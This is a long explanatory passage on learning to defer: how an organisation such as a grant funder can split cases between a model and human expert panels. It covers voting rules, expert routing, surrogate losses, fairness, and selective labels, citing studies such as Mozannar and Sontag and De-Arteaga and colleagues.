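Extra readers help most on moderately difficult cases, not the hardest ones. Going from one reader to three prevents the most errors when each reader is right about 79% of the time. At 60%, it prevents only about half as many, and below 50%, the majority of a panel is more likely to be wrong than a single reader.

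The organisation must also choose between reading many cases and reading a few thoroughly. Suppose the model would get 25% of the easiest 133 deferred cases wrong, and a panel of three experts would get 21.6% wrong. If the model decides these cases, the organisation can assign five experts to each of the remaining 200, and total errors fall from 105 to 99. Automating cases that a panel would judge better can therefore reduce total errors, if the panel's time prevents more errors elsewhere.

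### When readers make the same mistakes

All these figures are calculated as if reviewers err independently, which they seldom do. Three reviewers may trust the same misleading summary or share a prejudice from the same training. Suppose that such a shared influence leads all three to the same answer on half of the deferred cases, that this answer is right 70% of the time, and that they judge independently on the rest. The majority's error rate is then 25.8% instead of 21.6%, which halves the gain over a single reviewer.

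Even readers who have nothing in common can make the same errors, because almost anyone would misjudge some cases. Suppose each reader is right on 95% of the straightforward cases and 45% of the misleading ones, and the deferred cases are split evenly between the two. Each reader's average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three is almost always right on the straightforward cases but wrong on about 57% of the misleading ones, so it is wrong on 29% overall. Over the 333 deferred cases, using three readers instead of one takes three times the effort and avoids three errors.

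An organisation can't detect this problem by checking how often pairs of readers agree. In the example with deceptive cases, the correlation between any two readers' errors is about 0.3, and the panel keeps about 10% of its gain. If the same correlation came from occasional shared influences, as in the earlier example, the panel would keep about 70%. The organisation therefore has to test whole panels on cases where it knows the right answer.

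Measurements of this are scarce. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) paid 170 online workers to judge whether Twitter posts were offensive, with about ten workers per post. The average worker matched the reference label 77% of the time, and the majority matched it 87% of the time. If ten workers of that accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have matched it about 96% of the time. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could mistakes in the reference labels, and what counts as offensive is partly a matter of opinion.

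A second reader with different knowledge adds more than one with the same background as the first. It also helps if members write down their judgments before discussing a case, because people who follow the first speaker add little to that speaker's opinion.

### Majority, unanimity and rescue

A panel also needs a rule for turning several opinions into one decision. Suppose the funder defers 300 applications, of which 30 are deserving. Each reader approves 80% of the deserving ones and rejects 80% of the others, independently of the other readers. As before, rejecting a deserving application counts as a loss of 10, and approving an undeserving one counts as a loss of 1.

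| Rule | Readings | Deserving missed | Undeserving passed | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 300 | 6 | 54 | 114 |
| Both of two readers must approve | 600 | 11 | 11 | 119 |
| Either of two readers can approve | 600 | 1 | 97 | 109 |
| Majority of three | 900 | 3 | 28 | 59 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 696 | 3 | 28 | 59 |

Requiring both readers to approve produces the fewest errors, because most of these applications are undeserving and this rule rejects nearly all of those. It also rejects more than a third of the deserving ones. If one reader's approval is enough, the funder loses only about one deserving applicant but advances 97 undeserving ones. Ignoring reading time, this second rule is the best in the table when missing a deserving application is more than about 36 times as bad as passing an undeserving one. It also suits an organisation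 that wants strong safeguards against wrongful rejection. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" applies a rule of this kind to applications that its model would reject.

Using a third reader only for disagreements gives the same decisions as a majority of three, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Here the first two disagree on 32% of applications, so the funder needs 696 readings instead of 900. Many breast-screening programmes read mammograms this way.

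However, the third reader faces harder cases. If that reader is right on only 60% of the disputed applications, the error rate rises from 10.4% to 16.8%, only slightly better than a single reader's 20%. If the reader is right on 90% of them, the error rate falls to 7.2%. An organisation with one outstanding expert may therefore do best to keep that person for disagreements. However, that expert would never see the cases on which the first two readers make the same mistake.

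The choice of voting rule need not affect whether triage is worthwhile. Raghu and colleagues repeated their test with lower voting thresholds, including one that required only one vote out of three to refer a patient, and dividing cases between the network and doctors still worked better than using either alone.

Settling disagreements with a third reader is a simple way to vary the panel size from case to case. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains a system to choose the panel size in advance, with few experts for simple cases and more for ambiguous ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, this was more accurate than a fixed panel size for the same average consultation cost. The funder can get some of the same benefit without training a system, because disagreement between the first two readers already shows that an application is difficult.

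### Choosing which experts to ask

Panel members also have different strengths. A funder might send a chemistry proposal to the chemists on its panel, and a trained system may find less obvious strengths from the experts' past decisions.

Keswani and colleagues' system weights each person's judgment according to the case, then combines these judgments with the model's prediction in a weighted vote. In a simulation with 20 artificial annotators, most of them biased against posts in African-American English, the model alone was right 89% of the time. A version of the system also designed to keep errors low for the worst-served dialect reached 98%, even with only five annotators per post.

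With the 170 real workers, the gain was smaller. The weighted committee reached 85%, compared with 78% for the model alone, but a simple majority of the workers had reached 87%. When the system had to choose smaller committees, it needed about 60 members to match the model. Keswani and colleagues suggest that there were too few past answers per worker to tell the workers apart. Their data on dialects support this. Of the 170 workers, 92 did better on posts that were not in African-American English, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 did better on posts that were, by an average of 7.1 points. With fewer than 100 posts per worker, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points, so many of these apparent specialists may not be specialists. A grant panel whose members each read 50 proposals a year would have the same problem.

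Routing can also overload the best experts. If one expert is better than all the others on every type of case, a system that considers each case separately will send every case to that person. Keswani and colleagues reduce this tendency by ignoring randomly chosen experts during training, so the system learns to use the others too, but this doesn't cap anyone's workload.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) do set such limits in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates each expert's chance of judging each case correctly, then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's work, within everyone's capacity. Assigning cases together can improve the results. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one application. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first correctly and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%.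 If the funder assigns the first application to the better reader, Ana takes it and Ben gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second raises this to 1.8, an improvement the funder would miss by considering each application alone.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that a model had flagged as possible fraud, using nine simulated analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, DeCCaF did better than a method that sends each case to the best analyst who still has time. In the sixth, the result was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. The test gave the model only about a tenth of the cases, so it is better evidence about how to divide work among analysts than about how much to automate.

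If the most skilled analyst keeps getting the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may underestimate that analyst's skill. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data on what each person does well.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) reports that in many real settings a small group of experts is the best choice for most cases, which makes it harder to learn when to use the others. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that adding experts can make the trained system fit its data less well.

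*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses settings where the available experts and their accuracy change over time, and the organisation learns only whether the person it asked was right. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule as cases accumulate. For a small panel with few past decisions, sorting cases by declared field and capping each member's workload may work as well as any of these methods.

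### Asking experts about part of a case

An organisation can also save effort by asking experts to judge only part of each case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, people judge only a few, and a formula combines the two sets of scores to predict the paper's overall rating.

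In its simplest form, their rule for choosing an aspect takes the variance in the human judgment that the model's scores don't explain and multiplies it by the square of that unexplained part's effect on the overall rating. Suppose the unexplained part of the human score for evidence has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each point of it moves the overall rating by 0.8. The value of asking about evidence is then 0.8² × 0.5² = 0.16. If the standard deviation for clarity is 1 and the effect is 0.2, the value of asking about clarity is only 0.04, so people should judge evidence first.

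The size of the gap between human and model scores doesn't matter in itself. If the model scores every paper's originality two points too high, the formula can subtract two points without an expert's input. A model that gives nearly every paper the same score is a bigger problem, because its scores don't help predict which papers people would rate highly.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive language model, recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected when asked directly for a verdict. A formula using only the model's scores on the ten aspects predicted the average reviewer rating with a typical error of about 0.70 points. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten.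 With two other language models, the error was within 0.013 points of the error from full human review.

The rule chose strength of evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist of those three aspects would have done just as well. Versions that adapted to each paper did slightly worse, and choosing the aspects where human and model were likely to disagree most was clearly worse.

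In this test, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers about selected aspects. The same reviews supplied the ratings that the formula had to predict. When they took the judgments from one reviewer and the ratings from the others, three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when both came from the same reviews. They make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge even one aspect. The savings could be larger where the parts of a case are separate documents, such as the budget and the research plan in a grant application.

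The rule also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it and a judgment that rarely varies can't improve predictions much on average. But the rare application with a serious ethical problem may be the one that most needs a human reader. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects people must always judge, which adds one question per case. They also recommend a full human review of a random sample, because a language model can repeat the same mistake across many cases, and nobody will notice if people never check the aspect it gets wrong.

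## How is a deferral rule learned from data?

To use the cost comparison, the funder has to estimate from past rounds how often its model and its panel err on each kind of application. It can then fit a deferral rule to a model it already has, or train the model and the rule together so that the model suits the panel.

### The system loss

For an application x, let y be the right answer, h(x) the model's decision and m the panel's decision. The rule r(x) is 1 if the application goes to the panel and 0 if the model decides. If ℓ is the loss from a decision and c is the cost of a review, the loss of the whole system is the average, over all applications, of

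*(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m, y) + c).*

For each application, r(x) sets one of the two terms to zero. Learning to defer means choosing h and r to minimize this average.

Much of the research sets c to zero and counts all errors equally. The best rule then defers whenever the panel is more likely than the model to be right, even if only slightly. A funder that pays for its panel's time needs to set c above zero.

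### Why a less accurate model can be the better partner

Suppose the funder has 600 applications in established fields and 400 in a new one. Its model is very simple and can only compare each applicant's number of publications with a single cutoff. Ten publications is a sensible cutoff in the established fields, but three works better in the new one. The shares of correct decisions are:

| | Established fields | New field | All applications |
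|---|---|---|---|
| Model, cutoff of ten | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Model, cutoff of three | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| Panel | 95% | 60% | 81% |

A model trained for its own accuracy will use the cutoff of ten. If the panel then decides the established fields and the model decides the new one, they make 30 + 160 = 190 errors, as many as the panel would alone. With the cutoff of three, the total falls to 30 + 40 = 70, although the model is less accurate overall, like the specialised machine in Greenwood and colleagues' example.

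Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested this idea on 200 artificial data sets, each with two groups of cases and a simulated expert who was good at one of them. Training a simple model to complement the expert gave a system that was 6.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than training the model separately. The gain appeared only when they excluded the cases that the expert got right from the model's own training.

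A more flexible model could learn a different cutoff for each field, so specialisation matters most when the model is simple or the data are scarce.

### The first method, and its claim about fairness

In 2017, Madras and colleagues trained a model that outputs both a prediction and a probability of deferring the case. They trained the two outputs together to reduce the expected system loss. To make the system fairer, they added a penalty for differences between two groups' false positive and false negative rates.

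They claimed that such a model can make the system fairer even when the human is biased, because it can defer at different rates for different groups. They tested this on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending, and on health insurance records. The model counteracted a strongly biased decision-maker in this way. In another test, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's judgments about younger defendants or male patients. The model then deferred more often on the cases that the decision-maker judged reliably, and the best combinations were more accurate than the model or the decision-maker alone.

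These tests used neural networks as the decision-makers instead of people, and gave them information that the model lacked. In the test on defendants, that information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the outcome to be predicted and which no judge could know. The method can also correct only biases that show up as errors against the recorded answers. If the funder's records reflect its panel's prejudice against small universities, the panel will look accurate on applicants from those universities, and the model will keep sending them to the panel.

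Later evidence also shows that deferral can make a system less fair than either the model or the expert alone. Mozannar and Sontag combined a model that detects offensive tweets with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured discrimination as the difference in false-alarm rates between the two groups of tweets. It was 0.03 for the expert and 0.226 for the model, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. An organisation therefore has to measure fairness on the final decisions.

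The 2017 training method also had a fault. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their version of it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it learned never to defer. The model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model always looked like the better choice.

### Surrogate losses and what "consistent" means

Minimising the system loss directly is difficult. Training usually changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. But the system loss counts errors, and a small step usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to change the parameters. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that should lead to the same decisions as minimising the system loss.

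Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "panel" as an extra answer alongside "deserving" and "not deserving". The model divides a total of 1 among the three answers, and the system follows the one with the largest share. For each past application, the loss is

*−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "panel"),*

where the second term counts only if the panel was right.

Suppose applications of a certain kind have a 70% chance of being deserving, and the panel judges 80% of them correctly. The shares that minimise the average loss are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which gives about 0.39 for "deserving", 0.17 for "undeserving" and 0.44 for "panel". "Panel" should have the largest share here, because the panel is right 80% of the time and the model would be right only 70% of the time by answering "deserving". If the panel were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be about 0.44,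 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, and it became the standard starting point for later work. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so it does not cover the funder's single cutoff.

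The surrogate loss can fail when the model is simple. Suppose the panel was right about an application. If one model gives "panel" a share of 0.9 and the right answer 0.05, its loss is about 3.1. If another gives each 0.475, its loss is about 1.5. The surrogate therefore rewards the model for learning the right answer even for applications it should leave to the panel, and a simple model can do so only by getting worse at the applications it should decide itself.

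Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, corrected this with the loss

*−2 × log(share of the right answer + share of "panel"),*

where the share of "panel" again counts only if the panel was right. Both models in the example now have a loss of about 0.1, so the first pays no penalty for specialising. This loss is "realizable-consistent": if some model and rule of the permitted type make no errors at all, minimising the loss will find such a pair.

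Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their realizable H-consistent loss was also Bayes-consistent. Neither guarantee implies the other (*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, 2025). *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presented losses with both.

Later work has tried to repair other faults in the 2020 surrogate. One is that the share assigned to "panel" poorly estimates the panel's accuracy. In theory, a share of q corresponds to an accuracy of q/(1 − q), so a share of 0.6 would imply an accuracy of 150%.

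Another fault appears when there are several experts, because each expert who was right adds a term to the loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that if six out of eight experts were right, the case has seven times its normal weight in training. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice between model and expert matters least. A proposed repair rewards only one correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the others who were right, and rare specialists can end up never being selected.

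Montreuil and colleagues instead separately estimate the right answer and each expert's chance of being right. They report that theirs was the only method they compared that did better than the model alone in all three of their tests on real data.

### Why the best linear pair is hard to find

Simple models suit small data sets, so it would be useful to find the best pair of linear rules, one for making the model's decisions and one for choosing which applications to defer. A linear rule computes a weighted sum of an application's features and compares it with a threshold.

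If a single linear model can classify all the training cases correctly, linear programming will find it quickly. Mozannar and colleagues proved that it is much harder to find a pair of linear models, one to classify cases and one to decide when to defer. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

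In the hardness proof, the expert rejects everything. The system then approves a case only if the deferral rule sends it to the model and the model approves it, so the case must pass two linear tests. Earlier work showed that finding two such tests from examples is hard.

Their exact method turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which commercial software exists. For each past application i, the variable rᵢ is 1 if the panel gets it, and tᵢ is 1 if the model is wrong about it. The model's mistake counts only when tᵢ is 1 and rᵢ is 0. Writing this as a product would make the problem much harder to solve, so the program uses a further variable, φᵢ, which must be at least tᵢ − rᵢ and at least 0. It then minimises

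*the sum of φᵢ + rᵢ × (1 if the panel was wrong, otherwise 0).*

The funder can cap the deferral rate, or require equal error rates for two groups, by adding a constraint. Each past application adds two yes-or-no variables, which slows the method down, so it only works for data sets of moderate size.

On one artificial data set with 1,000 cases, the lowest possible error rate was about 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the 2023 surrogate 17.8% and the best older method, Mozannar and Sontag's, 21.4%. The exact method missed the minimum because the model and deferral rule that work best on the training cases may not work best on new ones. The hardness result describes the worst case. In tests where a linear model and a linear deferral rule could together avoid all errors, ordinary training with the 2023 surrogate came close to zero errors.

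### Fitting a rule to an existing model

Many organisations already have a model or buy one they can't retrain. They can still fit the deferral rule afterwards, an approach researchers call post-hoc.

The simplest method chooses two thresholds on the model's score. Madras and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest loss. But thresholds can't separate two applications with the same score, even if the panel is much better at judging one of them. A more flexible method also predicts when the panel will be wrong, as Raghu and colleagues did with photographs of the eye. CoDoC, a system for medical images, also learns its deferral rule after the model is trained.

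Training the model and the deferral rule together helps much only in some settings. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method was right about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for two separately trained models. The gap was smaller in detecting offensive tweets, where the simulated expert was less accurate on African-American English than on other tweets. There the joint method was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the separate models.

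Recent theory has also narrowed the gap. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) shows that rules fitted in a second stage can have both kinds of consistency, provided that the only extra penalty is a fixed amount for each consultation. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a rule that needs no training. The rule uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one.

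A funder with a reasonably good model should probably start with a post-hoc rule. When panel members change, the funder only has to refit the rule, whereas a model trained to complement the old panel may specialise in the wrong cases for the new one.

### The demand for expert judgments

Most of these methods learn from past cases for which the organisation has both an expert's judgment and the right answer. The two must come from different sources. If the funder treats the panel's past decisions as the right answers, the panel will appear never to err, and if reviews are free, there will appear to be no benefit in letting the model decide any case. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the right answer and another radiologist's opinion as the expert's judgment.

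If a panel errs on about 10% of applications, the funder needs nearly 400 judged applications to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. It needs nearly 4,000 to do this separately for ten fields.

One way to reduce the number of expert judgments needed is to predict the missing ones. The surrogate losses only use whether the expert was right, which is easier to predict than what the expert would have said. Mozannar and Sontag had 5,000 images with human judgments and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict human errors, used its predictions to fill in the larger set, and then trained the deferral system on both. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models and 95.2% for the humans alone. It deferred 48% of the images, while the separate models deferred about 21%. Reviews were free in this test, and a modest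 fee could have reversed the ranking.

A probabilistic method from 2025 handles missing expert opinions during training. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing opinions from the current model and refitting the model using those estimates, with less weight on the uncertain ones. The same procedure sets how much work goes to each expert and to the model, so the organisation doesn't have to correct an uneven workload afterwards.

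Its test on images of colon tissue used the judgments of three real pathologists. The University of Surrey's press release *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the system "maintained high accuracy" with 70% of the judgments missing, which leaves an average of about one opinion per image instead of three. The release gives no accuracy figures.

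Extra information for experts can also be too expensive to collect for every training case. Suppose the funder can pay for a site visit before a reader judges an application, but has done so for only a few past applications. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses the reader's unaided judgments, which exist for every case, as a reference. Suppose the reader errs on 20% of applications unaided. If, after a visit, the reader errs on 10% of the applications they judged correctly unaided and 60% of those they misjudged, the error rate with visits is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The visits would not change the overall error rate, so they would not be worth paying for. The funder can use every past case to estimate the unaided error rate, and needs the few cases with visits only for the other two rates.

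Because human judgments are expensive, much of the evidence comes from simulated experts, typically programs that are always correct on some categories and answer at random on the rest. Mozannar and colleagues also tested their methods on five data sets with real human labels, including X-rays, offensive tweets and predictions of reoffending. The 2023 surrogate was competitive with the best alternative on each, and the combined system was often more accurate than the human or the model alone. In two of the five data sets, the consensus of several annotators counted as the right answer and the "expert" was one of those annotators chosen at random, so the expert's own vote could help decide whether the expert was right. All five tests also used judgments recorded earlier, so they can't show how people behave once a model removes the easy cases from their work.

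### Experts who change over time

A rule fitted to last year's judgments treats the panel's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy drops when people tire and improves with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that uses how far the expert is into a work session and whether the expert's recent judgments were correct. They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people labelling images. Compared with a rule that ignored time, it raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed the three people's real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. There were only 200 answers per person, so the smallest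 of these gains could be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from accounting for the regular change in experts' accuracy over a session. Withholding all information about recent correctness reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, and a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session did about as well. A funder could therefore get much of the benefit by checking whether its panel's accuracy falls late in the day. An expert's recent correctness matters more when the expert departs from the usual pattern.

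The rule also improved results in a test on chest X-rays, but there Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They warn that employers could use such records of whether decisions were correct to monitor individual workers.

### Learning while the system runs

The methods described so far learn from a fixed set of past cases. Online methods update the rule as new cases arrive, so they can also adapt when the available experts change. The method of Dang and colleagues compares the model only with the experts available at that moment. It usually takes the option that looks best, but occasionally picks one at random, because otherwise it would never learn that an expert it no longer chose had improved.

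The proven guarantee implies slow learning. In general, the average excess loss shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favourable condition, halving it takes four times as many cases.

The random choices are also a problem for screening, because the system picks among the model's possible answers as well as the experts. With two answers (approve or reject), three experts and a random choice in 5% of cases, the system would approve 1% of applications and reject another 1% regardless of merit. A funder could limit the random choices to experts, but the proof does not cover that version. The method also requires checking whether the model was right each time the model decides, which a funder usually can't do for the applications it rejects.

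*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the system learns the right answer only for deferred cases, after an expert has reviewed them. It also includes the cost of waiting for review. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 0.2, each day of waiting costs 0.05, and the panel finishes one application a day without making mistakes. If nobody is waiting, a deferred application takes a day and costs 0.25 in total, so deferral is worthwhile when the model's chance of error is above 2.5%. With 19 applications ahead of it, the application takes 20 days and costs 1.2, so the threshold rises to 12%. The algorithm also counts the delay each deferral causes for later cases, which raises the threshold further.

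A system that learns only from deferred cases may stop deferring some kind of case because the model happens to be right on the first few. It then never collects the data that would show the model is often wrong on that kind. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 50,000 cases, their formula puts the model's accuracy at only 7% if the first five reviews all find it right, and at 88% after 100 correct answers in a row. The system therefore defers heavily at first and assigns more cases to the model as evidence accumulates.

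Tests of the algorithm used mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with a language model giving the answers and simulated experts who were always right. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts reviewed each case before the next arrived, but greatly reduced total cost when cases piled up.

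## How can a deferral rule be tested when the right answer is often never seen?

The methods above learn from past cases whose right answer the organisation knows. But a funder sees only how the projects it funded turned out, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. An employer has the same problem with the applicants it turned down, and a child-protection agency with the families it decided not to visit. Researchers call such data selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

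Suppose a funder's panel has received 100 applications from small universities and funded 10, of which 7 succeeded. The share of all 100 projects that would succeed if funded could be anywhere from 7%, if all 90 rejected projects would have failed, to 97%, if they would all have succeeded. The funder can't tell from its own records where in this range the true figure lies, so it can't tell how often its panel was wrong to reject a project.

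### What the model learns to predict

A model has to learn from some kind of label, and the choice of label determines what its "accuracy" means.

If the funder trains its model on the panel's decisions, applicants from small universities will score about 0.10, because the panel funded 10 in 100 of them. These decisions are convenient labels because every past application has one, but accuracy then means agreement with the panel, including its prejudices.

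If the funder trains on later outcomes instead, it can use only the 10 funded projects, and the score rises to about 0.70. Accuracy is then measured only on projects the panel liked enough to fund. This may reveal little about the other 90, especially if applicants from small universities had to be outstanding to get through. Some hiring algorithms count every rejected applicant as a failure, which here would give a score of 0.07. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) avoids both this method and training on recruiters' decisions, because both treat past decisions as correct.

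An outcome can also measure the wrong thing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, but the workers want to know whether the child is at risk. Many children at risk need help that keeps the family together, so a model can predict removals well and still miss those children.

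A funder can also ask a reference panel of experts it isn't testing to study each case at length and agree on an answer. The panel can judge rejected applications as well as funded ones, so every application gets a label. Accuracy then means agreement with the panel, whose members may still all miss the same things. Careful reading is expensive, so a funder can probably afford it for a test set of a few hundred applications but not for all its training data.

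### Using the experts' decisions where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model on the experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently decide the same way, and on observed outcomes in the rest. This helps most where selective labels are the biggest problem. For example, if call workers always dismiss a certain kind of report, nobody investigates those reports, and the workers' decision is the only information available.

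Only one worker handled each call, so the records don't directly show whether workers would agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore train a model to predict what a worker would decide. If the model is calibrated, workers dismissed about 95% of the calls to which it gives a 95% chance of dismissal.

That could still reflect the habits of one person. Night-shift workers get different calls from weekday workers, so one worker may have handled nearly all the calls of one type. To check, the method estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. It treats a case as consistent only if several workers influence the prediction, mostly in the same direction, or if no worker noticeably influences it.

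De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated triage experts. The researchers knew which patients truly needed priority care because they had defined that need themselves. A model trained on hospital admissions ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not about 80% of the time. A model trained on the combined labels did so 86% of the time. Training only on the experts' decisions gave between 43% and 55%, so the method had extracted useful information from experts who were often wrong.

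Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, and the method is most vulnerable when none of them departs from it. In one simulation, every expert turned away every woman. The method treated their agreement as expertise, and the model ranked the right patient higher only 60% of the time. When the experts turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the method did not reduce overall accuracy, because their decisions were not predictable enough to count as consistent.

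No test that uses only the experts' decisions can distinguish such a prejudice from knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after the experts' decisions are added to the labels. In the simulation where every expert rejected every woman, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations of bias. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the experts had corrected a fault in the outcome data.

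They then used 46,544 real calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a model. The model trained on the combined labels was better at identifying calls where a social worker later confirmed the allegation or the agency offered services, although its training data included neither outcome. It was about as good at predicting removals. However, the comparison covers only calls that workers chose to investigate, so selective labels limit the test as well as the training.

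### When the panel supplies its own labels

A new programme has no past outcomes. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a company that asks a few employees to judge its first job applicants. A model learns from their judgments, gradually takes over most decisions and defers the uncertain ones to the same employees, without right answers from any outside source.

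Suppose 70% of the employees are biased against applicants from group A and 30% against those from group B. Each employee is always right about the group they aren't biased against, and right half the time about the other. An employee picked at random will be right about 65% of applicants from group A and 85% of those from group B. If three randomly chosen employees vote and their errors are independent, following the majority raises these figures to about 72% and 94%, so the gap grows from 20 to 22 percentage points.

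Keswani and colleagues prove that further training doesn't close a gap of this kind. The label comes from the employees themselves, and the system gives more weight to those who agree with the label. When the biased majority is wrong, the system therefore gives less weight to the employees who were right.

They address this by using rough prior knowledge of who is likely to judge which cases well. The company might first send applicants to employees with a similar background, which should give the model better labels from the beginning. They report that this produced accurate and less biased systems on two tasks. A funder could do something similar by giving applications from small universities to panel members who have worked at one. But if the funder is wrong about its panel members' strengths, it will have no outside answers with which to correct the mistake.

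### Choosing candidates in order to learn

An organisation can sometimes get the missing outcomes by letting through some candidates it is unsure about. Li and colleagues studied this idea using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications, and about 10% of the people they interviewed took a job there.

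Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both started from the results of 2,617 interviews held before 2018 and then chose among 39,947 later applicants, updating as results came in. The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm ranked them by

*estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty,*

where the uncertainty is greater for applicants who differ from those in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 10%, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point for one and 5 for the other. Their scores are about 12% and 20%, so the less familiar applicant gets the interview. The company then learns more from that interview than it would from another familiar candidate.

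| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by reweighting the results of applicants the company did interview. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain profile, each of those results counts ten times. This works only if the nine rejected applicants were not worse than the one interviewed in any way that recruiters could see but the data did not record.

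The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, so their choices could be compared. If recruiters could spot hidden merit, the few applicants a strict recruiter let through should have done better in interviews than those a lenient one chose, but they did not. The assumption that recruiters could not spot hidden merit is plausible here because they saw little more than a standard set of fields. A grant panel reads whole proposals and may know the referees, so a funder would have less reason to trust the same reweighting.

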